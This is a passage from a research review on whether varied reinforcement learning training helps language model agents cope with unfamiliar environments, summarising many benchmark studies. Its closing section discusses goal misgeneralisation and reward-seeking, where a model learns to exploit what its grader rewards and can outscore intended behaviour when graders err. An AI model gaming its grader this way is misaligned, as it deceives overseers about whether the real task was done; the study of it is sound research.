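where T is the number of steps and J_ent is the entropy-regularised objective, calculated with a more pessimistic reward. This reward is (log r)/T plus the entropy of the environment's own response. The logarithm heavily penalises very low rewards. For a fixed budget, extra entropy raises the guaranteed return as long as it doesn't cost too much reward.

The theorem as printed wrongly omits the −ε. In a one-step task where every action earns 1 and the agent chooses evenly between two actions, the printed formula gives a value of at least 2, but reward and entropy add up to only 1.69.

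The guarantee doesn't fit most language model agents well. It requires a positive reward at every step, while a household agent usually receives no reward until it finishes its task. No finite budget ε covers a disturbance that makes a previously possible result impossible, such as closing a location completely. The guarantee is better suited to disturbances that make familiar results less likely but still possible.

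In one experiment, Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a target, then placed an obstacle in the way. The agent trained with an entropy bonus used many routes and often got past the obstacle, while the agent trained for reward alone always used the same route and almost always hit it. In another experiment, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the most harmful way to move the hole. Both agents coped with small shifts, but only the agent trained with the entropy bonus coped with shifts of 1.5 and 2 centimetres. Neither coped with larger shifts.

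To help with unfamiliar conditions, an agent's behaviour has to vary where variation is safe. In a navigation task, the agent trained with an entropy bonus acted predictably near high-penalty areas and varied its path where it had more room. Adding random noise to the actions of the agent trained without the bonus sometimes got it past a new obstacle, but only by sending it through the high-penalty areas.

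### Household tasks with blocked locations

Fu and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly in ALFWorld. Their method, trajectory-guided joint policy optimisation (TJPO), adds a diversity bonus to GiGPO, which gives credit to individual steps as well as whole attempts. The spray-bottle example described agents trained with these two methods. The GiGPO agent took the same route in seven of eight attempts.

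The bonus compares trajectory descriptors, such as the share of an agent's moves that went to each location. The simplest approach would measure the diversity D of a whole group of attempts and add λD to every reward, where λ sets the strength of the bonus. In GRPO, this has no effect:

(rᵢ + λD) − mean(r + λD) = rᵢ − mean(r)

Adding the same number to every reward leaves the standard deviation unchanged too, so the advantages stay exactly as they were. TJPO therefore gives each attempt its own credit, the average distance between its descriptor and those of the other attempts:

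cᵢ = (1/(G − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ distance(i, j)

where G is the number of attempts in the group. It then standardises the credits within the group, as GRPO does with rewards, multiplies them by λ and adds them to the attempts' advantages.

In the baseline's spray-bottle attempts, the unusual route is 0.47 away from each of the other seven, so its credit would be 0.47. Each common attempt differs from only one other and would get 0.47/7 ≈ 0.067. After standardisation these credits become +2.65 and −0.38, and with λ = 0.3 they add +0.79 and −0.11 to the advantages. All eight attempts succeed, so GRPO alone would give no attempt an advantage over another, but the new credit makes the rarer route more likely.

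Failed attempts also receive this credit. If the unusual attempt had failed, its ordinary trajectory-level advantage would have been −2.65, and the bonus would have raised it only to −1.85. In this example, the failure would still be penalised for any λ below 1.

Across ALFWorld, rewarding variety in locations with λ = 0.3 raised the average distance between the locations used in successful attempts from 0.086 to 0.132, while success fell from 91.6% to 90.5%. Penalising repeated tokens when sampling from the baseline raised the distance to at most 0.090, which suggests that discouraging repetition in text does little to vary an agent's route. Rewarding variety in types of action instead of locations lowered success to 86.8%.

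To test unfamiliar conditions, Fu and colleagues selected 15 tasks from 14 scenes, each solvable with an object from either of two kinds of location, such as a countertop or a dining table. They made each kind unavailable in turn, which gave 30 cases, and ran eight attempts at each. In the disruption test, the agent learned that a location was closed only by trying to use it, which used up one step. In the user-constraint test, the instructions listed the locations to avoid, and visiting any of them counted as failure. The table gives success rates in percent for the baseline and for TJPO with λ = 0.5.

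| Condition | GiGPO | TJPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| User constraints | 77.1 | 85.4 |
| Disruption | 77.9 | 85.4 |

Because the test closes both kinds of location in turn, a varied first choice gives no advantage on average. An agent that never changed course would succeed in about half the cases, whether it always went to one kind or divided its visits evenly. The baseline and TJPO both did much better, so both must often have changed course. If each agent first tries one of the two kinds of location, and succeeds at its normal rate when that kind is open, the disruption results imply that the baseline recovered from about 57% of blocked first choices and TJPO from about 73%. On these assumptions, TJPO did better because it recovered more often when its first choice was blocked.

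This comparison comes closest to a causal test in a language model agent, because the two training methods were meant to differ only in the bonus. But each method had only one training run, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain under disruption runs from about 1 to 14 points even if all 240 attempts per condition are treated as independent. The true uncertainty is larger because the attempts repeat the same 30 cases. The bonus may also have helped by giving the agent more practice at searching different places during training, whether or not the finished policy remained diverse.

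The choice of tasks favours the hypothesis. Every task had a verified alternative solution, and the two solutions differed in length by at most two actions. Fu and colleagues chose the tasks without looking at either agent's scores, but the results do not cover tasks with only one solution or environments other than ALFWorld.

### Recognising the problem and changing course

ALFWorld makes a closure obvious by rejecting the action, but software often gives a less clear signal. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that type commands into a computer terminal. Its system examines a successful attempt, finds something the attempt relied on and changes it. It might, for instance, make a folder read-only when the agent had assumed it could save files there. The instructions and the test for success stay the same. The system keeps a changed task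 only if the original solution now fails and another one works.

On the main set of 140 task pairs, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% on the original tasks to 53.4% on the changed ones. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success after the change. GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks (94.5% against 92.7%) but fell to 61.9%, while Kimi-2.6 fell only to 74.7%. Telling the agents in advance what had changed recovered 72% of the lost performance on average, so they could often carry out another solution once they knew they needed one.

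GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something had changed in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. The models that adapted poorly more often repeated an approach that had already failed and gave up sooner. Singh and colleagues didn't count each model's strategies, so Grok-4.20 might have lacked alternatives or not tried the ones it had. Either way, these results suggest that an agent's response to failure matters at least as much as the variety of its first attempts.

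Training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on unchanged tasks raised its success rate from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original test tasks and from 7.1% to 11.1% on the changed versions. The gap between the two widened from 29.2 to 45.8 points. However, the success rate on changed tasks stayed at about a fifth of the rate on original tasks, so in relative terms the model became neither more fragile nor better at adapting.

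Prompting can encourage an agent to change course. Singh and colleagues took a model already trained on some changed environments and asked it to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. This raised its success on new changed tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%, and a model trained with the labels from the start reached 37.9%. Rewarding particular patterns of labels added less than one percentage point in two versions and lowered success to 25.1% in a third, so an agent can evidently produce the labels for good problem-solving without succeeding more often.

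### Better generalisation with less variety

Training can move diversity and generalisation in opposite directions, as Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each answer. The researchers compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that learned to summarise Reddit posts, and then tested both versions on news articles.

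GPT-4 judged the RLHF model's summaries better than the supervised model's on both Reddit posts and news. But when Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, the RLHF model's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning than the supervised model's. A third measure, based on whether sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Increasing the KL penalty lowered both the quality and the diversity of the summaries.

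The size of the advantage depends on how generalisation is measured. The RLHF model scored higher on news, but both models' scores fell by a similar amount between Reddit and news. In a separate experiment on following instructions, RLHF generalised much better than supervised fine-tuning on the hardest shift, to requests with several dependent steps. The diversity measures showed no meaningful difference in that experiment, possibly because they suit short texts better than long ones.

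These results rule out the idea that a model must produce more varied outputs to generalise better. They do not test what happens when a model's usual approach stops working, because each model wrote one summary per article and nothing prevented its usual approach from working. Alternative summaries are useful only if something chooses among them. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers from the supervised model and used the reward model to pick the best. This beat RLHF at summarising both Reddit posts and news articles, though RLHF did better at following instructions.

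A later paper, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), also found that performance in a new domain can rise as diversity falls. It repeated the move from Reddit to news with Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. When both stages of training used only Reddit data and GRPO followed supervised fine-tuning, a judge preferred Llama's news summaries to the reference summaries 59% of the time, up from 36% with supervised fine-tuning alone. For OLMo, the share rose from 39% to 43%.

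The best result came from supervised training on news summaries written by a larger model, which raised Llama's score to 83%. Karouzos and colleagues report that adapting models with such synthetic examples greatly reduced the drop in performance from changing domains but caused mode collapse, making the outputs much more alike. Practice in a new domain can improve performance there even as it narrows the range of answers. Because the training had made news familiar to these models, the result doesn't show that a narrow policy copes better with unfamiliar conditions.

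### A new goal instead of a blocked route

Even training designed to find several solutions may not prepare a model for a different goal. In *Do GFlowNets Transfer?*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with a GFlowNet objective on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They then tested the models on the Game of 42, which differs only in its target.

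The table averages results over nine sampling settings. Success means at least one correct answer in 20 attempts. The number of solutions is the average number of distinct correct answers per solved problem, measured on problems with at least seven. Each cell gives the value before and after GFlowNet training.

| Model | Success, 24 (%) | Success, 42 (%) | Solutions, 24 | Solutions, 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
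| Llama 1B | 6 / 24 | 13 / 18 | 1.5 / 2.2 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Llama 3B | 17 / 34 | 19 / 18 | 1.2 / 1.9 | 1.2 / 1.1 |
| Llama 8B | 21 / 35 | 35 / 35 | 1.2 / 1.5 | 1.6 / 1.6 |

(The 1B averages for solutions to the Game of 42 leave out settings in which the model solved nothing.)

GFlowNet training increased success and variety on the Game of 24 in all three models. On the Game of 42, only the smallest model solved noticeably more problems, and none found more solutions per problem. The study is small, with 20 training examples and 50 test problems. Gupta and colleagues also did not compare GFlowNet training with ordinary reward maximisation, so their results can't show which transfers better.

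The theory behind SMERL would lead us to expect this failure. An expression that equals 24 never equals 42, so none of the expressions the model learned for a set of numbers solves the new problem. Similarly, knowing several routes to the spray bottle helps when one of them is blocked, but helps much less when the task is to find a book.

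## Does training in more varied environments predict success in unseen ones?

Developers usually prepare an agent for an unfamiliar website or new software tools by varying its training. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to do this. Developers can add trajectories, which are further attempts at the same tasks. They can add tasks, which set new goals or starting positions under the same rules. They can also add environments, which change the rules about what the agent can do, what it sees or how the world responds. For example, a new chore in the same simulated kitchen is a new task, while a kitchen where the agent must call a robot's software functions instead of typing "open fridge" is a new environment. New environments usually bring new tasks, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse.

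### What would a predictive test need?

An experiment can show that extra environments help only if it adds them without adding anything else. Suppose one agent trains on 1,000 tasks from 10 environments, and another trains on 1,000 tasks from 100 environments with the same number of rollouts and updates. If the second agent does better in environments neither has seen, the extra environments are the likely reason. If the second agent had trained on 10,000 tasks, the gain might come from the additional tasks instead.

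A test of prediction also needs a measure of variety fixed before anyone sees the results. Otherwise researchers can search for some property that the most successful training set happens to have. The number of environments is the simplest such measure, but a thousand near-copies of one shop would score highly on it. Zhang and colleagues define a distance between two environments E and E′ that could replace it:

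d(E, E′) = max over π of D( P(z₁…z_H | π, E), P(z₁…z_H | π, E′) )

Here z₁…z_H is the record of observations, actions and feedback signals over the first H steps, and D is any measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The maximum is over a chosen set of probing policies. If no probe produces different records in the two environments, the distance between them is zero, even if their code differs.

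Calculating this distance doesn't require training an agent, so it could be fixed in advance. However, the distance can be large even when the differences are superficial. Total variation distance, a common choice for D, ranges from 0 to 1. If the descriptions of the first room in two kitchen environments are always worded differently, the distance between the environments is 1, even when the same actions complete every chore.

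### Procgen and the number of levels

The best-known earlier result comes from video games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple games in which a program generates the levels. They trained agents with PPO on between 100 and 100,000 levels, then tested them on new ones. The agents were small networks that learned from screen images, not language models.

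Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels in some games. In many games, adding levels eventually raised the training score too. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to easy levels preparing the agent for hard ones.

Every agent trained for 200 million steps, so those with 100 levels had 2 million steps per level and those with 100,000 levels had only 2,000. Variety therefore helped even though agents practised each level a thousandth as much. The experiment also fixed its measure of variety in advance and tested agents on unseen levels. But the test levels came from the same generator and followed the same rules as the training levels, so in Zhang and colleagues' terms the result is about adding tasks rather than environments.

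### From ten environments to two thousand

In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report the largest number of training environments for language model agents. They built 1,978, each consisting of a database and tools for reading or changing it. They trained agents on increasing numbers of these environments and tested them on four tasks outside this set: managing a database, searching the web, making tool calls over several turns and serving airline customers. The average score rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with all of them. The gains were large up to 500 environments and smaller after that.

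Web search accounts for half of this increase, with its score rising from 7.0% to 47.0%. Some of the increase may also come from the training examples themselves rather than the variety of environments. The "no environments" score of 18.4% is the average for untrained Qwen3-8B on the four tasks, so it apparently reflects no agent training. The full method includes supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 trajectories from another model, then reinforcement learning on 5,000 synthetic tasks.

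The scaling analysis gives the number of environments at each point but not the number of tasks, examples or updates, so total data and compute may not have stayed fixed. The flattening after 500 environments still suggests that the next 1,500 added much less than the first few hundred.

Dong and colleagues also report that token entropy rose during training, which they interpret as continued exploration. The rise doesn't show that variety in training preserves policy diversity, because they used DAPO's looser upper clipping limit, which tends to raise entropy by itself, and because token entropy doesn't measure how many different strategies an agent uses.

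Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found that too little variety in training environments can worsen performance in unseen ones. Their system, Agent World Model, uses GPT-5 to write the database, tools, tasks and checks for each environment. They trained Qwen3-4B on 10, 100 and 526 environments and tested it on benchmarks that the system was not built around. Training on 10 environments severely lowered performance, which they attribute to overfitting. Training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it further.

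In this experiment, the number of tasks grew with the number of environments. The full run used 3,315 tasks from 526 environments, or about 6.3 per environment, so 10 environments would supply about 63. The full run lasted up to 96 updates of 64 tasks each, or 6,144 task presentations including repeats. If the 10-environment run was as long, the agent saw each task almost 100 times, compared with about twice in the full run. The damage could come from repeating so few tasks, from seeing so few environments, or from both. Training on 63 tasks from 63 different environments would help separate these explanations.

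In the same study, Wang and colleagues also varied the quality of the environments while holding their variety fixed. They trained agents on the same tasks and tools, but had GPT-5 generate the tools' responses instead of running real code. The table gives overall success, in percent, before and after each kind of training. BFCLv3 tests function calls, and τ²-bench tests conversations with customers.

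| Model and test | Untrained | Invented responses | Real code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, BFCLv3 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| 8B, BFCLv3 | 53.8 | 52.5 | 65.9 |
| 14B, BFCLv3 | 61.3 | 67.7 | 70.2 |
| 4B, τ²-bench | 15.8 | 13.7 | 22.6 |
| 8B, τ²-bench | 26.4 | 31.3 | 33.5 |
| 14B, τ²-bench | 36.7 | 31.4 | 39.0 |

Training on the same range of tasks and tools lowered the score in three of the six cases when the responses were invented, a drop that the number of environments would not have predicted.

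Much of the transfer may also come from learning to call tools correctly. The 8B agent gained 26.7 points on the simplest BFCLv3 tasks and 1.1 on the hardest. Wang and colleagues also adapted the benchmarks to the Model Context Protocol, the tool-connection standard used in their training environments, so the agent was tested on new tasks through a partly familiar interface.

*Endless Terminals*, by Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), generates tasks for agents that type commands into a computer terminal. They trained models with PPO on 3,255 tasks, including processing data, managing logs and querying databases. The success rate of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 10.7% to 53.3% on new tasks from the same generator. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks written by people, it rose only from 2.2% to 3.4%, which is one extra task. A model based on Qwen3-8B improved more, from 1.1% to 6.7%, or from one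 task to six. These comparisons are between trained and untrained models and do not hold data or compute fixed, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from variety.

A fixed collection of environments can also become too easy as the agent improves. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' *SPADE* (2026), one language model both writes environments and learns to solve them. Its reward for writing an environment is the amount by which a hint raises its success rate. If it succeeds 80% of the time with the hint and 30% without, the reward is 0.5. The reward is zero if the environment is impossible or already mastered, because the hint makes no difference. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this method beat the strongest fixed collection by an average of 5.3 points on eight benchmarks not used in training. The gain may come from suitable difficulty or from practice at writing environments, as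 well as from variety.

### Varying the software around the agent

An experiment on agent harnesses comes closer to a predictive test. A harness is the software that connects a model to its task. It provides the instructions and the tools, displays the results, controls how much history is kept and may impose a way of working, such as planning first. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of each of these five components. For example, the tools have clear names in one version and meaningless names in another. Combining the versions gives 3⁵ = 243 harnesses for the same set of tasks.

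The 18 training harnesses were chosen without regard to performance. The rule was that every pair of versions from two different components had to appear equally often. Two components with three versions each have nine possible pairs, so the number of harnesses must be a multiple of nine. Nine harnesses are too few to balance all five components, so the smallest possible set is 18, in which each pair appears twice.

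The test used 18 other combinations, plus Claude Code, a commercial harness not among the 243. The table shows success rates, in percent, for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO. ClawGym-Bench and PinchBench contain practical computer tasks, such as working with files.

| Training harnesses | ClawGym-Bench, new combinations | ClawGym-Bench, Claude Code | PinchBench, new combinations | PinchBench, Claude Code |
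|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.3 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 41.0 |
| 3 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| 18, chosen at random | 47.9 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 48.7 |
| 18, balanced | 52.8 | 45.4 | 56.2 | 51.5 |

All these runs had the same training budget, so the improvement does not come from more training. Training on varied harnesses also barely reduced performance on the familiar one. With the basic harness on ClawGym-Bench, a larger model scored 59.8% when trained only on that harness and 59.6% when trained on 18 harnesses.

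Training on all 243 harnesses gave worse results than training on the balanced 18, even though the 243 included the test combinations. One reason may be that practice was spread too thinly. With 300 updates of 16 tasks each, an average harness gets about 267 tasks when there are 18 harnesses and about 20 when there are 243. There was also less contrast within each task. Bai and colleagues gave every task two similar harnesses, which differed in two components when drawn from the 18 but in only one when drawn from the full set. Balance cannot explain the worse results, because the full set is perfectly balanced too.

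The size of the benefit depends heavily on the single harness used for comparison. Bai and colleagues trained agents on four different single harnesses, and the basic one gave the worst results. Averaged over three benchmarks, agents trained on the balanced set scored 40.9% on new combinations, compared with 31.1% for the basic harness and 35.8% for the best single one. On Claude Code, a truly unfamiliar harness, the figures were 37.2%, 28.6% and 36.1%, so the lead over the best single harness was about one point.

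This study meets the three conditions better than the other language model experiments, since it fixes its measure of variety in advance, matches the training budget and tests on unseen harnesses. Its rule predicts that a balanced set will beat a random set of the same size, and the balanced set did so on both benchmarks. But the unseen harnesses are new combinations of components used in training, and the study provides no evidence about adding new kinds of task.

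### Which features of an environment help?

If the number of environments is a poor guide, some other property might predict which ones are worth training on. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for such properties in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one environment at a time and tested it in others, using ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. They trained for 150 updates per run and repeated each run with three random seeds.

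The untrained model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the experiments used two partly trained models as starting points. One had received 20 updates of reinforcement learning on WebShop, and the other had received supervised fine-tuning on data from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld. The table gives success rates, in percent, from the supervised starting point.

| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
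|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Training in any of the four environments lowered success in all the others, which is the "tax" of the title. The average loss was 2.2 points after SciWorld, 3.7 after Sokoban, 4.7 after WebShop and 6.7 after ALFWorld. Neither realism nor the amount learned explains this order. Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, did less damage than ALFWorld, a household simulation. When Liu and colleagues trained on Sokoban for another 150 updates, the agent improved far more at the puzzle and still did better in other environments than agents trained on ALFWorld or WebShop.

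They propose two properties that fit the order better. The richness of state information is the amount of text the agent must process, which they measure in characters. Planning complexity is the difficulty of putting together a long sequence of actions, which they measure by the average length of an attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps.

| Training environment | Characters per state | Average length in steps | Average loss elsewhere, in points |
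|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 |

The measure of planning mostly reflects how often the agent fails. If the model succeeds in Sokoban 14.1% of the time and the average length is 44.0 steps, its successful attempts take about 7 steps. The same calculation gives about 14 steps for ALFWorld, which supposedly requires less planning. Liu and colleagues intend the measure to include how hard the goal is to reach, but it cannot distinguish long plans from low success rates. They also chose both properties after seeing how the four environments ranked, and they describe this part of the evidence as indicative.

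### Does irrelevant information help?

They then tested richness directly by adding irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training attempts, such as a remark in ALFWorld that the wall is blue. The goal, actions and reward stayed the same. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, in the environments not used for training. The averages cover three environments for the supervised start and two for the WebShop start, because SciWorld remained too hard.

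| Starting point and training environment | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop start, ALFWorld | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| WebShop start, WebShop | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| WebShop start, Sokoban | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 |
| Supervised start, ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| Supervised start, WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Supervised start, Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

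The added text reduced the loss in all six cases, but the average never exceeded its level before training. This is stronger evidence than the ranking of four environments, because the comparison changes only one feature and keeps the task the same. The agent may learn to identify relevant information instead of relying on a fixed layout.

Some of the benefit could come from familiarity with the test environments. Liu and colleagues suggest several distractors for ALFWorld, including a monitor showing a random WebShop page. An agent trained with this distractor would have seen pages from a supposedly new environment. In the run that trained on WebShop and then ALFWorld, the distractors raised success on WebShop from 15.2% to 23.8% but lowered it on Sokoban from 14.0% to 11.2%.

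Reasoning before acting had a larger effect in some runs. Without it, the agent that started from WebShop training did slightly better in ALFWorld, with 77% success instead of 73%, but its success on WebShop fell to 0.8%, compared with 15.2% for the agent that reasoned. Zhang and Zhang found that agents learn ALFWorld faster without reasoning, but this may make them worse at other tasks. Skipping reasoning did not always hurt performance elsewhere, since an agent trained on WebShop without reasoning did better on Sokoban than one that reasoned.

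### Transfer within an environment, across environments and in sequence

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, using five environments and two Qwen2.5 models. Besides ALFWorld and WebShop, they used SearchQA, where the agent answers trivia questions with a search engine; TextCraft, where it makes items using Minecraft-like recipes; and BabyAI, where it follows instructions in a grid world.

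Agents were first trained on only the easier or only the harder tasks in an environment. The table gives the 7B model's success rate on the harder tasks, in percent.

| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easier tasks | Trained on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
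| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easier tasks gave most of the benefit of training on harder ones, because the agent learned how the environment works. That knowledge helped much less in other environments. Each row of the next table shows the 7B model after training in one environment, and the last column gives its average change in the other four.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Change elsewhere |
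|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

This model gained an average of 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in other environments. The 3B model gained an average of 50.7 points in the training environment and 3.3 points in others. Transfer was usually positive, but the average gain in other environments was less than a tenth of the gain in the training environment.

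Training on SearchQA raised success on WebShop by 18.5 points, plausibly because the agent learned to write better search queries. Xi and colleagues describe an example in which the trained agent searched for the important details, while the untrained one pasted the whole request into the search box. They suggest that the 7B agent trained on BabyAI did badly on WebShop because it had come to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. But the 3B agent trained on BabyAI gained 13.1 points on WebShop while the 7B agent lost 18.3, so a property of the environment alone cannot predict both results.

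These data are also a small test of Liu and colleagues' idea, since by their count WebShop had much richer observations than ALFWorld. On the three test environments that neither agent had seen, the WebShop agent gained an average of 7.1 points at 7B and 5.1 at 3B, while the ALFWorld agent gained 2.3 and 4.4. The difference is in the predicted direction at both sizes, though this is a single pair of training environments.

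The two studies disagree about whether training in one environment usually helps or harms performance in others. This may be partly because they used different models, but they also measured different things. Liu and colleagues gave their model some WebShop training before the main experiments, so much of its later loss on WebShop is forgetting. Xi and colleagues started from a model with no such training, so it had less skill from recent training to lose.

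Xi and colleagues also trained agents in one environment after another. The agents often forgot little of what they had learned earlier. An agent trained on WebShop and then TextCraft reached 82.5% on TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9% from training there alone, and its WebShop score hardly changed. But training in a second environment did not always improve performance in unseen ones. An agent trained only on TextCraft scored 38.3% on WebShop, and further training on BabyAI reduced this to 23.0%.

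The order of training also mattered. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave scores 15.6 points higher on TextCraft and 10 points higher on ALFWorld than the reverse order. Both agents had trained in the same two environments, so a measure based only on which environments are in the training set would predict equal results. Training on all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing them, but the agents were tested on the same five, so this comparison doesn't measure success in unseen ones.

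### Is variety more important than the training method?

Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) argues that it does. In one task, the model combined four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another, the model navigated city streets, and the test replaced compass directions with instructions such as "left" and "right". The table gives the percentage success rates under the changed rules for the text versions of both tasks.

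| Task | Before further training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that the supervised models had failed largely because their training instructions never varied. If every training prompt says that a king counts as 10, a model can learn to reach the right answer without using that sentence, and it keeps using 10 when the rule changes. If the value varies across training examples, the model has to use the rule in the prompt to answer correctly.

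The experiments used the card game and Sokoban. Supervised models trained on varied prompts followed new versions of the instructions without losing accuracy on the original version. Training on examples with written reasoning helped the models solve harder problems, such as larger Sokoban boards and games with five cards. With both changes, supervised training matched or beat the reinforcement learning baselines on these two tasks. The original result therefore shows a weakness of supervised training on uniform prompts, which is a narrower claim than the original paper's title makes.

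Supervised training on varied data may not protect a model's ability in environments the data leaves out. When Liu and colleagues trained models on Sokoban, success on WebShop fell only from 38.3% to 34.0% for the model with supervised preparation, but from 34.4% to 15.0% for the model without it. The effect reversed for Sokoban, which was not in the supervised data. After training on WebShop, the prepared model's success on Sokoban fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other model's stayed at about 13%.

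Bai and colleagues compared supervised training and reinforcement learning in a more realistic setting. They first trained models through a single harness, OpenClaw, and tested them on Claude Code. Supervised training averaged 35.1% with the 4B model and 38.1% with the 30B model, ahead of reinforcement learning at 33.4% and 36.3%, the opposite of what Chu and colleagues' title would suggest. Both methods processed about 38,400 trajectories, but the supervised models went through the same 12,800 three times while the reinforcement learning models generated new ones. Reinforcement learning on the balanced set of 18 harnesses did best, with 37.2% and 41.2%, so variety made a larger difference than the choice of method. The comparison lacks supervised training on the same 18 harnesses, which would show whether the gain requires reinforcement learning. Training across many harnesses favours behaviour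 that works in all of them, which might be careful reading of instructions or a general habit of seeking reward.

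## What general habits does varied training favour?

An agent can earn reward throughout training by reading instructions carefully or by working out what a grader will reward. Both habits can carry over to new environments, so a high success rate there doesn't show which one the agent learned.

In one of the Procgen games, the coin that the agent had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examines such failures, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, and finds that more varied training can reduce them. If the coin's position changes from level to level, running right no longer reliably earns the reward.

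Varied training helps less when the wrong goal a model learns is reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model that guesses correctly what the grader rewards earns high reward in every environment, so adding environments does not penalise it. Where the grader makes mistakes, such a model can earn more than one that does what its developers intended.

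Geodesic, a research group, illustrates the problem with a toy model of two motives. Both lead to success equally often in training, but one fails outside it. Runs that start with different mixtures of the two have identical success rates throughout training. Only the run that starts with more of the good motive generalises well, because the more common of two equally rewarded options tends to take over. The model has a single task, so it doesn't show what happens when an agent trains on many.

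### How a rare habit can win

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, extends this kind of analysis to many environments. It divides attempts into those in which the model reasons about reward and acts on that reasoning, and those in which it relies on habits suited to the environment. Let p be the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, S the expected reward of such an attempt, and L the expected reward of any other attempt. The post calls S the reward-seeking skill and L the local skill. The expected reward in one environment is

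J = p·S + (1 − p)·L

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, and each has its own logit. Small gradient steps on J change these logits at the following rates, each multiplied by a constant for how easily that quantity is learned:

- for p: p(1 − p)(S − L)
- for S: p·S(1 − S)
- for L: (1 − p)·L(1 − L)

Reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it earns more reward than the local habit. A habit improves faster the more often the model uses it, so a rare one improves slowly even if it works well.

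Learning in one environment can also transfer to others. If there are N similar environments, and what the model learns about reward-seeking transfers fully to all of them while local skills don't transfer at all, the first two rates become N times as large and the third stays the same. In this example, reward-seeking starts at 1% of attempts, with both skills at 20% and equally easy to learn.

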